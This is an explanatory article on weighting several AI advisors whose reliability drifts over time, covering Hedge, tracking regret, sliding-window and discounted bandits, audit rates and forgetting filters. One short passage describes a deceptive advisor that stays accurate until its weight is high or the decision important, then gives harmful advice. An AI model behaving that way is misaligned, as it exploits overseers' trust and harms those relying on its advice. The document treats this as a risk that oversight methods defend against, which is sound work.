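# How to adjust trust in several AI advisors whose reliability changes over time

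## The overseer's task and why a lifetime record misleads

People and organisations often put the same question to several AI systems. A hospital may run three language models over the same notes, and a forecasting team may ask four models for the chance that a bill passes. The answers differ, and an overseer has to turn them into one decision. Once the outcome is known, the overseer can see which systems did well and must decide how much weight to give each one next time.

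The *overseer* is the person or program that receives the advice, makes the decision and sets the weights. An *advisor* is an AI system that gives an answer or forecast which the overseer may use. An advisor's *weight* is its share of influence on the decision, and it serves as the measure of trust. An advisor's *reliability* is its probability of being right, or its expected loss, on the questions the overseer is asking now. *Drift* is any change in reliability over time, whether gradual or sudden, unintended or strategic.

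If the advisors' reliability didn't drift, the overseer would mostly just need to keep score for enough rounds that the best advisor stood out. But when reliability drifts, a long record also includes evidence of how reliable an advisor used to be, which can easily outweigh the evidence of how reliable it is now.

Computer scientists have studied this task since the late 1980s under the name "prediction with expert advice". The "experts" can be people, weather models or fixed rules of thumb. The mathematics does not depend on the kind of expert, so it applies directly to AI advisors.

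### The repeated decision

In each round, the advisors give their reports, and the overseer combines them into one answer using the current weights. The overseer then learns the *verified outcome*, a correct answer or an actual event that it can use to score each advisor. It calculates each advisor's loss and changes the weights for the next round.

If the advisors give probabilities, the overseer can combine them in a weighted average. For example, forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined forecast of 0.73. If the advisors give plain answers, the overseer can hold a weighted vote, or pick one advisor at random with probability equal to its weight. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the random pick and assumes that the overseer afterwards sees the losses of all advisors, including those it did not follow.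 Real overseers often cannot see all these losses.

Theorists usually describe the round as a game. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), for instance, an adversary chooses the outcome after the advisors have made their predictions. Theorists include the adversary so that their results hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, whether or not a real adversary exists.

*Loss* is a number that measures how bad an answer was once the outcome is known. Plain answers usually get a loss of 0 if right and 1 if wrong, so total loss is the number of mistakes. Scoring probabilities requires a finer measure. Let p be the probability an advisor gave to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is (p − y)². The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 gets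 a Brier score of 0.01 and a logarithmic score of about 0.11 if the event happens, and 0.81 and about 2.30 if it does not. The two scores differ most at the extremes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while an advisor that gave probability zero to something that then happened has an infinite logarithmic loss, and its total stays infinite however well it forecasts afterward.

Both scores reward honesty in a precise sense. Suppose an advisor believes the event has probability q and reports p. Its expected Brier loss is

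q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, so the advisor does best by reporting p = q. The logarithmic score has the same property. The simple distance between p and y does not, because an advisor that believes 0.6 minimises its expected distance by reporting 1. A good deal of the theory nevertheless uses this distance, including the lecture notes *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010).

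The standard measure of the overseer's own performance is *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best single advisor, chosen with hindsight. Total loss alone is not enough because it also depends on how hard the questions are. An overseer with low regret has done about as well as if it had known from the start which one advisor to follow.

### Hedge, and what it takes for granted

The best-known rule for setting weights is *Hedge*, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) traces it to a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who generalised the weighted majority algorithm of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. The overseer starts with equal weights, unless it has some reason to favour one advisor. After each round it multiplies every advisor's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with that advisor's loss,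 then rescales so that the weights again sum to one:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · exp(−η ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(−η ℓⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of advisor i, ℓᵢ is its loss in the round just finished, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a positive number the overseer chooses. Since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the weight after many rounds depends only on the starting weight and the advisor's total loss, so ten mistakes last year have the same effect as ten mistakes this morning.

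The update can also be read as Bayes' rule. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls the new weights the posterior distribution, the Bayesian term for beliefs after seeing the evidence. With the logarithmic score and η = 1, the match is exact, because exp(−ℓᵢ) is then the probability that advisor i gave to what happened. For example, suppose two advisors each have weight 0.5, and one forecasts 0.9 and the other 0.6. If the event happens, multiplying each weight by the forecast gives 0.45 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. A Bayesian who believed that one of the two advisors was giving the true probabilities, and thought each equally likely to be the one, would get the same numbers.

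A similar reading works for plain right-or-wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Hedge then matches a Bayesian who believes that exactly one advisor is the informative one and that it is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−η)). A learning rate of 1.1 corresponds to an informative advisor that is right 75% of the time, and a rate of 0.1 to one that is right only 52.5% of the time. (A weight of 0.99 therefore does not mean that the advisor is 99% accurate. It means that, on these assumptions, the advisor is almost certainly the best of the pool.)

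The Bayesian reading also shows that Hedge assumes the best advisor never changes, which is hard to see from the update formula. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) writes out the probability model behind Hedge, in which the active expert in each round is, with certainty, the same as in the round before. Hedge is therefore the right way to learn which advisor is best when the best advisor stays the same.

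### Two advisors, one of which declines

We will use the following example throughout. Advisor A is right 90% of the time for the first 100 rounds and 60% of the time afterwards. Advisor B is right 75% of the time in both periods. The overseer sees only the outcomes and isn't told that A's accuracy drops after round 100.

By round 100, A is expected to have made 10 mistakes and B 25. After that, A averages 0.40 mistakes per round and B averages 0.25, so A's 15-mistake lead shrinks by 0.15 per round and disappears after another 100 rounds. Until then, a rule that counts the whole record ranks A first, although B is now more accurate by 15 percentage points.

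| Round | A's expected mistakes | B's expected mistakes | A's lifetime accuracy | A's current reliability | Hedge weight on A, η = 0.1 | Hedge weight on A, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 90% | 90% until now | 0.82 | above 0.99 |
| 150 | 30 | 37.5 | 80% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 75% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 70 | 62.5 | 72% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The table shows the weights Hedge would give if the mistakes came exactly as expected. A higher learning rate η strengthens the overseer's preference for A, but at any η the weights cross at round 200, when the totals are equal. Tuning Hedge, at least in this form, therefore does not remove the delay, which comes from relying on the total.

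The delay also grows with the length and accuracy of the advisor's good record. Had A been right 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds before its fall, its lead would have been 150 mistakes and would have taken another 1,000 rounds to disappear. A milder decline also takes longer to show. If A had fallen only to 70% after round 100, its lead would have shrunk by 0.05 mistakes per round and lasted another 300 rounds.

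Real runs vary around these figures. If the two advisors err independently, the difference between their totals at round 200 has a standard deviation of about 8 mistakes. Since the gap then closes by 0.15 of a mistake per round, a deviation of that size moves the crossing about 56 rounds earlier or later. This variation is also why the overseer cannot simply discard old evidence. If it counted only the last 20 rounds, it would react to the fall much sooner, but during A's good period it would find B level or ahead in about one window in seven.

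Ordinary regret does not reflect the problem. An overseer who follows A for all 200 rounds makes 50 mistakes in expectation. B also makes 50, so the overseer's regret against either advisor is zero. Yet an overseer who followed A to round 100 and B from then on would have made only 35. *Tracking regret*, which does reflect the problem, is the overseer's total loss minus that of the best sequence of advisors with a limited number of switches, again chosen with hindsight. With one switch allowed, the overseer who stayed with A has a tracking regret of 15. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz call the same quantity the k-shifting regret, where k is the number of switches.

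Without a limit on switches, the overseer would be compared with someone who always followed whichever advisor was right and erred only when both were wrong. If the advisors' errors are independent, that person would average 12.5 mistakes in 200 rounds, and no overseer without foresight could come near that.

### Where drift comes from

An advisor's reliability can change because the questions change, because the advisor changes, or because the advisor behaves well only while that serves it.

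A change in the questions can alter an advisor's reliability even when the advisor stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, held language models fixed and grouped dated test questions by period. Accuracy changed with the date of the questions, and the direction depended on the task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on later questions drawn from news articles but worse on later questions about predicting scientific citations. Using 19 open-source models and 12 datasets, they then compared predicting a model's next score from its latest score alone with predicting it from the mean of its whole history. The latest score gave an average error about a third smaller when they worked year by year, and about a fifth smaller month by month. This is fairly direct evidence against using the lifetime record to estimate present reliability.

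This is weaker evidence about how to weight advisors. From month to month, the latest score did not help in choosing the best model, because much of the change was common to all the models and did not affect their ranking. An overseer sets weights by comparing advisors, so a decline that affects all of them equally does not make the weights wrong, though it may be a reason to trust none of them. Over years, the ranking did change, and methods that took dates into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two accuracy points below the best one.

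Users' questions shift too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the test period. The models trained on earlier prompts lost more often as the number of months between those prompts and the test period grew. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers without verified outcomes, so the result reflects which answers it preferred more than which were correct.

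The advisor itself can also change while its name stays the same. Most overseers request an AI system by name through a provider's API, the interface that programs use to send it questions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that some of these names are moving aliases. A program that requests "gpt-4o" gets whatever model the provider currently attaches to that name, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is meant to stay fixed. Even a name with a date in it can be reassigned to a different model. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that the name of its March preview model now pointed to the May version.

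The clearest measured case comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly tested four GPT models over 18 months, using the same prompts and test set. The models had to predict band gaps, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. GPT-4o's error differed from its 18-month average by as much as 43%. The researchers attribute this to a change that OpenAI made to the service on 20 November 2024, which took effect within a day. The other three models, one of them fine-tuned for the task, varied by 9% to 19%. Whether GPT-4o's error rose or fell in November, its scores from before that day are a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

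*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved.

It is harder to say how often such changes happen, because providers seldom announce them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, a rate of 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, an overseer with five advisors might expect about four changes a year. But the rate per service ranged from zero for OpenAI's 19 services to more than two a year at one host of openly available models. The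 method also detects any change in a model's output, whether or not the model has become less accurate. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

Sometimes the product around a model changes while the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three separate causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The company's API was unaffected. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and the company's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The difference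 between channels was starker for xAI's Grok 4. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that when asked through xAI's website to rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, Grok 4 gave scores averaging 33 in October 2025 and 71 two weeks later. Through the API, the average was about 25 both times. An overseer who tests an advisor through one channel and uses it through another may therefore have a record that doesn't reflect the advice they receive.

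Advisors also change in different ways. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, had people grade three services on 240 fixed prompts every week for ten weeks. One service held steady, one improved, and one got worse from the sixth week. Wiese could tell when the decline began but not why. This kind of drift makes earlier weights wrong because it changes which advisor is best.

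Not every change in a score is drift, though. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models daily in August 2026 and found that their ranking changed. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on the 23rd and the 26th. The paper attributes this to real variation in performance. But with only about a hundred tests a day, chance in the models' answers may explain much of it, and an overseer who shifted weight after each change in ranking could well be responding to noise.

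Strategic drift occurs when a *deceptive advisor* chooses when to be accurate in order to cause harm or gain something later. Its record can look just like advisor A's, with 100 good rounds followed by a fall in accuracy. But a deceptive advisor can wait to give bad advice until its weight is high or the decision is important, whereas the timing of a provider's update or a shift in the questions doesn't depend on the overseer's weights.

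Overseers can respond to drift in three broad ways. *Filters* keep a probability estimate of each advisor's current reliability and gradually discount old evidence. They require the overseer to describe roughly how reliability changes. Some rules offer *worst-case guarantees*. One is fixed share, a version of Hedge that returns a little weight to every advisor each round. These guarantees require no assumptions about why or when advisors change, only that losses are bounded and that some sequence of advisors with few switches would have done well. *Equal weights* give the plain average of all advisors, on the assumption that the records are too short or too unstable to tell the advisors apart and that none is bad enough to drag the average down.

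## Scoring advisors when outcomes are late, costly or only partly seen

Filters and the rules with worst-case guarantees both use each advisor's loss in every round, which the overseer often doesn't have. The outcome may arrive months later or never, it may cost money to establish, or it may show only how good the followed advice was. Any of these gaps can bias the record, and the weights then reflect that bias as well as the advisors' reliability.

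### What to record

Before anyone knows the outcome, the overseer should store each advisor's report, the date, the type of question, and the exact model name and channel. When the outcome arrives, the overseer adds it with its own date. If the overseer consults only some advisors in a round, it should also store the probability with which it chose each one. Dividing scores by these probabilities corrects for consulting some advisors more often than others.

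An advisor has to report its forecast before the event, because afterwards it may already know the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call collecting forecasts on open questions and waiting for the outcomes the gold standard. The usual shortcut is to test a model on past questions while hiding everything published after a certain date, but they found that later information often gets through. A web search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned material on the US Electoral College, which is relevant only because of what happened in January 2021.

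The type of question matters because an advisor's average depends on which questions it receives. If the overseer sends its hardest questions to A, A can be better than B on every type of question and still have the lower average.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose an overseer asks two advisors how likely each of 100 events is to happen within a year. Forty of them will happen, at times spread evenly over the year. After three months ten have happened, and these are the only questions with known answers, all of them yes. An advisor that gave every event a probability of 0.8 has an average Brier score of 0.04 on these ten, where lower is better. One that gave every event 0.4, the correct rate, has 0.36. At the end of the year, the scores over all 100 questions are 0.40 and 0.24. A rule that updates whenever an answer comes in would have moved weight to the worse advisor throughout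 the year.

Paleka and colleagues found a related flaw in two published forecasting test sets. A model could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in the other, just from knowing that the questions had already closed.

The remedy is to score a question only once every possible answer could have been confirmed, which here means waiting until the year ends even for events that happened in January. This makes the record fairer but less current. If outcomes in the example of advisors A and B arrived 50 rounds late, no rule could react to A's drop in reliability before about round 150, and following A in the meantime would lead to an expected 7.5 extra mistakes.

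Some outcomes are never observed, and the missing ones are seldom a random sample. A hospital that orders a biopsy only when its advisors suspect cancer will not learn about many of the cancers they all missed. The overseer can reduce this problem by picking some cases at random and paying to find out the true outcome, whatever the advisors reported.

### When another model gives the verdict

Many overseers avoid waiting for outcomes by having another language model, a *judge*, score the answers. For example, *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to choose among interchangeable services, such as search engines, by having a small Llama model score each reply, which takes 64 milliseconds on average.

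*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how a judge's errors distort measured accuracy. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. An advisor with true accuracy θ then has an expected measured accuracy of

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

B's 75% is unchanged, but A's 90% is measured as 84% and its later 60% as 66%, so a 30-point fall looks like an 18-point fall. An overseer who knows both error rates can correct a measured score by subtracting 0.3 and dividing the result by 0.6. The division also enlarges the chance error, so the overseer needs nearly three times as many rounds for the same precision.

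This correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every advisor, which is false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts the wrong answers it would have given itself. Judges also underrate models stronger than themselves. Suppose the judge above accepts half of the wrong answers from a related model whose true accuracy is 70%. That model's measured accuracy is then 78%, which ranks it above B. The paper recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each advisor, against verified outcomes.

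Adding judges has limited benefit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that going from one to five copies of a small judge raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Using different models helps more, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) still found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair had that correlation, averaging the ten would reduce chance error about as much as averaging three or four independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

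A change of judge can also look like drift in the advisors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured a bias towards padded answers of 0.55 for a small Qwen judge and about 0.13 for a stronger one from MiniMax. An overseer who upgraded from the first to the second would see the scores of its wordier advisors fall even though the advisors hadn't changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models, found almost no bias towards length, so the size of the effect probably depends on the test. It also found that a judge could move as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. A judge's record on other people's questions is therefore weak evidence, and the overseer needs a sample of its own questions with verified outcomes.

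### Full and partial feedback

With *full feedback*, the overseer can score every advisor in every round. Forecasts usually allow this if the overseer pays for all the reports, because whether a bill passes doesn't depend on which forecast the overseer believed. With *partial feedback*, the overseer can score only the advisor it consulted. This happens when asking everyone costs too much, or when the outcome shows only how the chosen advice turned out, as with a treatment plan. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), which a gambler can only try one at a time.

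Partial feedback increases regret even when the advisors' reliability doesn't change. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) simulated 60,000 rounds with six language models of fixed reliability and limited how many rounds were scored. With 5,000 scored rounds, regret was about 214 if each scored round revealed all six models' scores and about 2,296 if it revealed one. Part of the gap arises because full feedback yields six times as many scores, but 1,000 rounds of full feedback, or 6,000 scores, still left a regret of only 673.

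An overseer with partial feedback that always consults the apparent best advisor can keep choosing the worse one. Suppose it tries B 20 times at the start and B gets 11 or fewer right, which happens about 4% of the time to an advisor with 75% accuracy. B's record is then 55% or lower. When A falls to 60%, A still looks better, so the overseer never consults B again and never corrects the mistake. Drift adds to the problem because the overseer will eventually notice if the advisor it consults gets worse, but it won't notice if another improves, unless the advisors tend to change together.

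Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved how much this can cost. They measure regret against always consulting whichever advisor is currently best. Let R be the overseer's expected regret over T rounds in which nothing changes. Extreme cases aside, there is a variant of the same task, in which a poor advisor becomes the best one for a while, where expected regret is at least

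C · T / R,

with C a constant that depends on the advisors' accuracies. To see why, suppose the overseer consults the poor advisor N times in all. Some stretches of roughly T/N rounds then contain hardly any checks, and the improvement can fall in one of them. Good rules for a stable world consult poor advisors only about log T times, so they can miss an improvement for a time proportional to T/log T. The overseer can't make both regrets small, and the larger of them is at least √(CT). As long as advisors may change, it has to keep checking the ones it doesn't favour.

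### Sliding-window upper confidence bounds

Garivier and Moulines also analyse a rule that schedules these checks by itself. The overseer first consults each advisor once. After that, it looks only at the last τ rounds (the window) and gives each advisor i the total

X̄ᵢ + √(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / Nᵢ).

Here X̄ᵢ is the advisor's average score within the window, on a scale from 0 to 1, Nᵢ is the number of times the overseer consulted it there, and t is the current round. The constant ξ sets how much checking the rule does, and the two researchers used ½ in their simulations. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. The overseer consults the advisor with the highest total, records the score, drops the oldest round from the window and repeats. If the overseer neglects an advisor, its Nᵢ falls as old rounds leave the window, and its bonus grows until its total is the highest and the overseer consults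 it again.

With a window of 200 rounds and ξ = ½, if A is right 90% of the time and B 75%, the totals balance when the overseer consults A in about 165 of the 200 rounds and B in about 35. The bonuses are then 0.13 and 0.28, and both totals are about 1.03. Consulting B leads to about five extra mistakes per 200 rounds. In return, if A falls to 60% and scores match expectations exactly, the overseer consults A in fewer than half of the next 100 rounds. A rule that counted the whole record would still rank A first throughout those 100 rounds.

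The theorem behind the rule bounds the expected number of times the overseer consults an inferior advisor. The bound has two main terms. One is proportional to T ln τ/τ, which shrinks as the window grows. The other is proportional to τ times the number of changes, because each change can mislead the overseer for a whole window. Balancing them gives a window of 2√(T ln T/Υ), where Υ is the number of changes. If the overseer asked ten questions a day and every change affected accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues' rate of about four changes a year for five advisors would give a window of about 173 rounds, or 17 days. This is only a rough guide, because the overseer doesn't know the number of changes in advance.

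### Discounted linear bandits and ParetoBandit

A *linear bandit* estimates how good each advisor is on the question at hand, whereas a sliding window treats all questions alike. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) combines a linear bandit with gradual forgetting in a program that sends each question to one of several language models.

1. The program turns the question into a vector x of 26 numbers that summarise its content.
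2. For each advisor it keeps a matrix V, the sum of xxᵀ over past questions, and a vector b, the sum of each score times its x. It predicts the advisor's score on the new question as xᵀV⁻¹b. (If x were just the number 1, V would be the count of past questions, b the total score, and the prediction their average.)
3. It adds a bonus proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is large when the advisor has seen few similar questions, and subtracts a penalty for price. The penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the overseer's budget.
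4. It consults the advisor with the highest total.
5. When the score arrives, it multiplies that advisor's V and b by 0.997 for every round since their last update, then adds the new evidence. A result from 231 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one, and one from 1,000 rounds ago about 5%.

The program also raises the bonus of advisors it hasn't used lately, by a factor of up to about 14. It stores x with each question, so it can still use a score that arrives hours later.

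Taberner-Miller tested the program on 1,824 questions from public benchmarks with three models. Llama-3.1-8B had an average quality of 0.793, Mistral-Large 0.923 and Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.932. Gemini cost about 500 times as much per question as Llama. Each test had three phases of 608 questions: normal, changed and restored.

In the price test, Gemini became almost free in the middle phase. Under the tightest budget, average quality rose by 0.071 as the program moved questions to Gemini. After the old price returned, spending went back to 1.04 times the budget. A version that forgot old evidence but didn't control spending reached 5.5 times the budget. Forgetting made it less certain about models it had rarely used, so it tried them again even when they were expensive.

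The other test lowered Mistral's quality to 0.75 but kept its price the same. Under a medium budget, Mistral's share of the questions fell from 71% to 50%. That still looks high, because Llama's average was now higher than Mistral's at about an eighteenth of the price, although Mistral may have remained the better choice for some questions. When Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and overall quality reached 97.5% of its original level. The program was thus slow to detect the recovery of an advisor it had been using less. In further tests, quality returned to at least 97% within 608 questions only if Mistral's reduced score had been no more than about 17% below the system's normal average. With 1,216 questions, the limit was about 30%.

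When Taberner-Miller chose the settings by performance in a stable period alone, the best choice was never to forget old data. An overseer who tunes on a quiet month will probably make the same choice and discover the problem only when an advisor's reliability changes.

All of these results come from offline tests in which one judge model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied the scores without delay. Two other judges ranked the three models in the same order, but they picked the same best model as DeepSeek-R1 on only about half the questions. The program has no proven bound on regret.

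### Choosing the window and the audit rate

Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, separate checking from ordinary use. In a random fraction ρ of rounds, the audit rate, the overseer scores all the advisors. It then estimates reliability from the audits in the last W rounds. With high probability, the error of each estimate is at most

c √(s L / (ρW)) + (total change in the last W rounds),

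where s is the number of question features that matter, L is a logarithmic factor and c is a constant. A longer window reduces the chance error in the first term but lets more obsolete data into the second. A shorter window follows changes and needs more audits to be equally precise. The best W is proportional to (T√(s/ρ)/V)^(2/3), where V is the total amount of drift over T rounds. Eight times as much drift calls for a window a quarter as long, while an audit rate one eighth as high calls for a window twice as long.

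Lee and Wong prove both the error bound and that small errors lead to low regret. The error bound assumes that an advisor's expected score is a roughly linear function of a few features and that audits are unbiased, which may well not be true of a judge model's audits. The regret result needs neither assumption, as long as the overseer has a valid limit on the errors from some other source. Their only evidence that the method works in practice is a simulation with invented models. It ran for 4,800 rounds with two abrupt changes, an audit rate of 28% and a window of 700. The windowed rule achieved 97.6% of the score of a rule given the true reliabilities, but so did a rule that kept the whole history, so the simulation gives almost no reason to prefer a window. A rule that never updated after the first 400 rounds still achieved 96.9%.

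The audit rate is often the tighter constraint. Suppose the overseer follows A but checks B on a random 5% of 1,000 rounds, for a total of 50 checks. If B's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/50), or about 6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 87%. Fifty checks can barely distinguish B from an advisor with 60% accuracy and can't reliably distinguish it from one with 65%. If the overseer has to act on B's advice to score it, the checks also cause an average of 7.5 extra mistakes when A is 90% accurate.

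These 50 checks are spread over all 1,000 rounds, and B may have changed during that time. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for shorter windows. Its last column shows how far off old results would make the estimate if B's accuracy had changed by 30 points 100 rounds ago.

| Rounds counted | Checks at 5% | Margin | Checks at 20% | Margin | Error from old results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
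| 200 | 10 | ±27 points | 40 | ±13 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 25 | ±17 points | 100 | ±8 points | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±12 points | 200 | ±6 points | 27 points |

At 5%, no window in the table gives an estimate that is both recent and precise, so the overseer can expect to catch only large improvements in B, and to catch them late. It can do better by checking more often when an advisor is new or after a suspected update, as Lee and Wong suggest. Estimating B's accuracy over 1,000 rounds to within 5 points would take about 290 checks, or about 800 if the verdicts came from the judge described earlier, with its 10% and 30% error rates.

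## Estimating drifting reliability with a filter

A filter discounts old results gradually, whereas a sliding window gives each result full weight until it drops out. A filter also measures the uncertainty in each reliability estimate. Filters differ mainly in how they model changes in reliability, for instance as small steps or occasional jumps.

### Counts that fade

The simplest filter keeps two numbers for each advisor, s for successes and f for failures, and estimates the advisor's reliability as

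(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 start a new advisor at 0.5. The formula is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes what a Bayesian believes about an unknown probability after s successes and f failures, if every value seemed equally likely beforehand. Seven successes and one failure, for instance, give 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed it for rating traders in online markets. To allow for changes in behaviour, they multiply both counts by a *forgetting factor* λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, before adding each new result:

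new s = λs + 1 and new f = λf after a success,

new s = λs and new f = λf + 1 after a failure.

With λ = 1 the filter keeps every past result at full weight, and with λ = 0 it uses only the latest one. A half-right answer can add 0.5 to each count, and a result on an important question can add more than 1.

With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a result from 14 rounds ago counts about half as much as a new one. In the example of advisors A and B, A's estimated accuracy n rounds after its fall is then about

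0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ,

if results match expectations and we ignore the starting values, which affect both advisors equally. This reaches B's 0.75 when 0.95ⁿ is one half, at n = 13.5. B therefore overtakes A after 14 rounds, compared with 100 without forgetting. The length of A's good record also stops mattering. After 1,000 good rounds the delay would still be 14 rounds.

Fading also makes the estimates noisier. The faded average of a long record is only as precise as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) rounds, or 39 rounds at λ = 0.95. During A's good period, the true gap between the advisors is 0.15 and the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.08, so B looks better about 4% of the time. Noise also makes the timing of the reversal less predictable than the expected figures suggest. The chance that B looks better is about 38% ten rounds after A's fall, 66% after twenty and 80% after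 thirty.

| Forgetting factor | Rounds of evidence the counts can hold | Rounds until B overtakes A | Standard error of the gap at round 100 | Chance that B looks better at round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.121 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.085 | 4% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 31 | 0.060 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 0.055 | 0.3% |
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | 100 | 0.053 | 0.2% |

The second column is an upper limit. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that forgetting can make strong certainty impossible, because the counts never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.95, an overseer who has watched a perfectly steady advisor for ten years is no surer of its accuracy than one who has seen 20 results.

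They also worked out when forgetting helps. Their test case is an advisor that moves at random among four hidden states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. If it stays in the same state less than half the time from one round to the next, forgetting makes the estimate worse, because recent results are then a poor guide to the next answer and the long-run average of 50% is a better guess. If the advisor almost never changes state, the best forgetting factor is again close to 1. Forgetting helps between these extremes. By their formula, the estimate for an advisor that keeps its state 90% of the time has a mean squared error of about 0.109 without forgetting and 0.036 with a factor of 0.6.

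The overseer still has to choose the factor, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no sound method for choosing it in earlier work. One suggestion was 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of rounds over which reliability stays roughly constant. For advisor A, which held steady for 100 rounds, this gives a factor of 0.99 and a delay of 49 rounds, but the overseer would have had to guess the number of steady rounds in advance.

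The choice of forgetting factor matters little in some settings. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiated with one another repeatedly, and the honest ones used fading Beta counts to identify adversaries. Recomputing trust from the logs with different factors gave detection rates of 86.5% at 0.5, 89.8% at 0.7, 91.0% at 0.9 and 89.8% without forgetting. These recalculations all used the same logged evidence, so they don't show how the agents would have negotiated with a different factor.

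### A Kalman filter for gradual drift

A forgetting factor says how quickly evidence ages but not why. The *Kalman filter*, a standard tool in engineering for tracking moving objects, starts from an explicit model of the drift. The usual choice is a *random walk*, in which reliability moves up or down by a small random amount each round. Let W be the variance of that movement, and let V be the variance of a single outcome around the advisor's true reliability. The filter keeps an estimate m and a variance P, which measures how uncertain m is. In each round it

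1. adds the possible drift to the uncertainty: R = P + W;
2. computes the *gain*, the share of the surprise to act on: K = R / (R + V);
3. moves the estimate towards the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: new m = m + K(y − m);
4. reduces the uncertainty, because it has seen another result: new P = (1 − K)R.

For an advisor that is right 75% of the time, V is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Let the drift variance W be 0.0005 per round, which means that reliability typically moves by about 2 percentage points a round and 22 points over 100 rounds. If the overseer starts out knowing nothing, the first result gets a gain of about 0.31 and the second about 0.24. After that the gain keeps falling until the uncertainty added in step 1 equals the uncertainty removed in step 4. It settles where

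R = (W + √(W² + 4WV)) / 2,

which gives R = 0.0099 and K = 0.050. Step 3 then reads new m = 0.95m + 0.05y, the same update as a faded average with a forgetting factor of 0.95. An overseer who uses that factor is in effect assuming drift of about this size. The settled gain is roughly √(W/V), so an overseer who overestimates W fourfold only doubles the gain.

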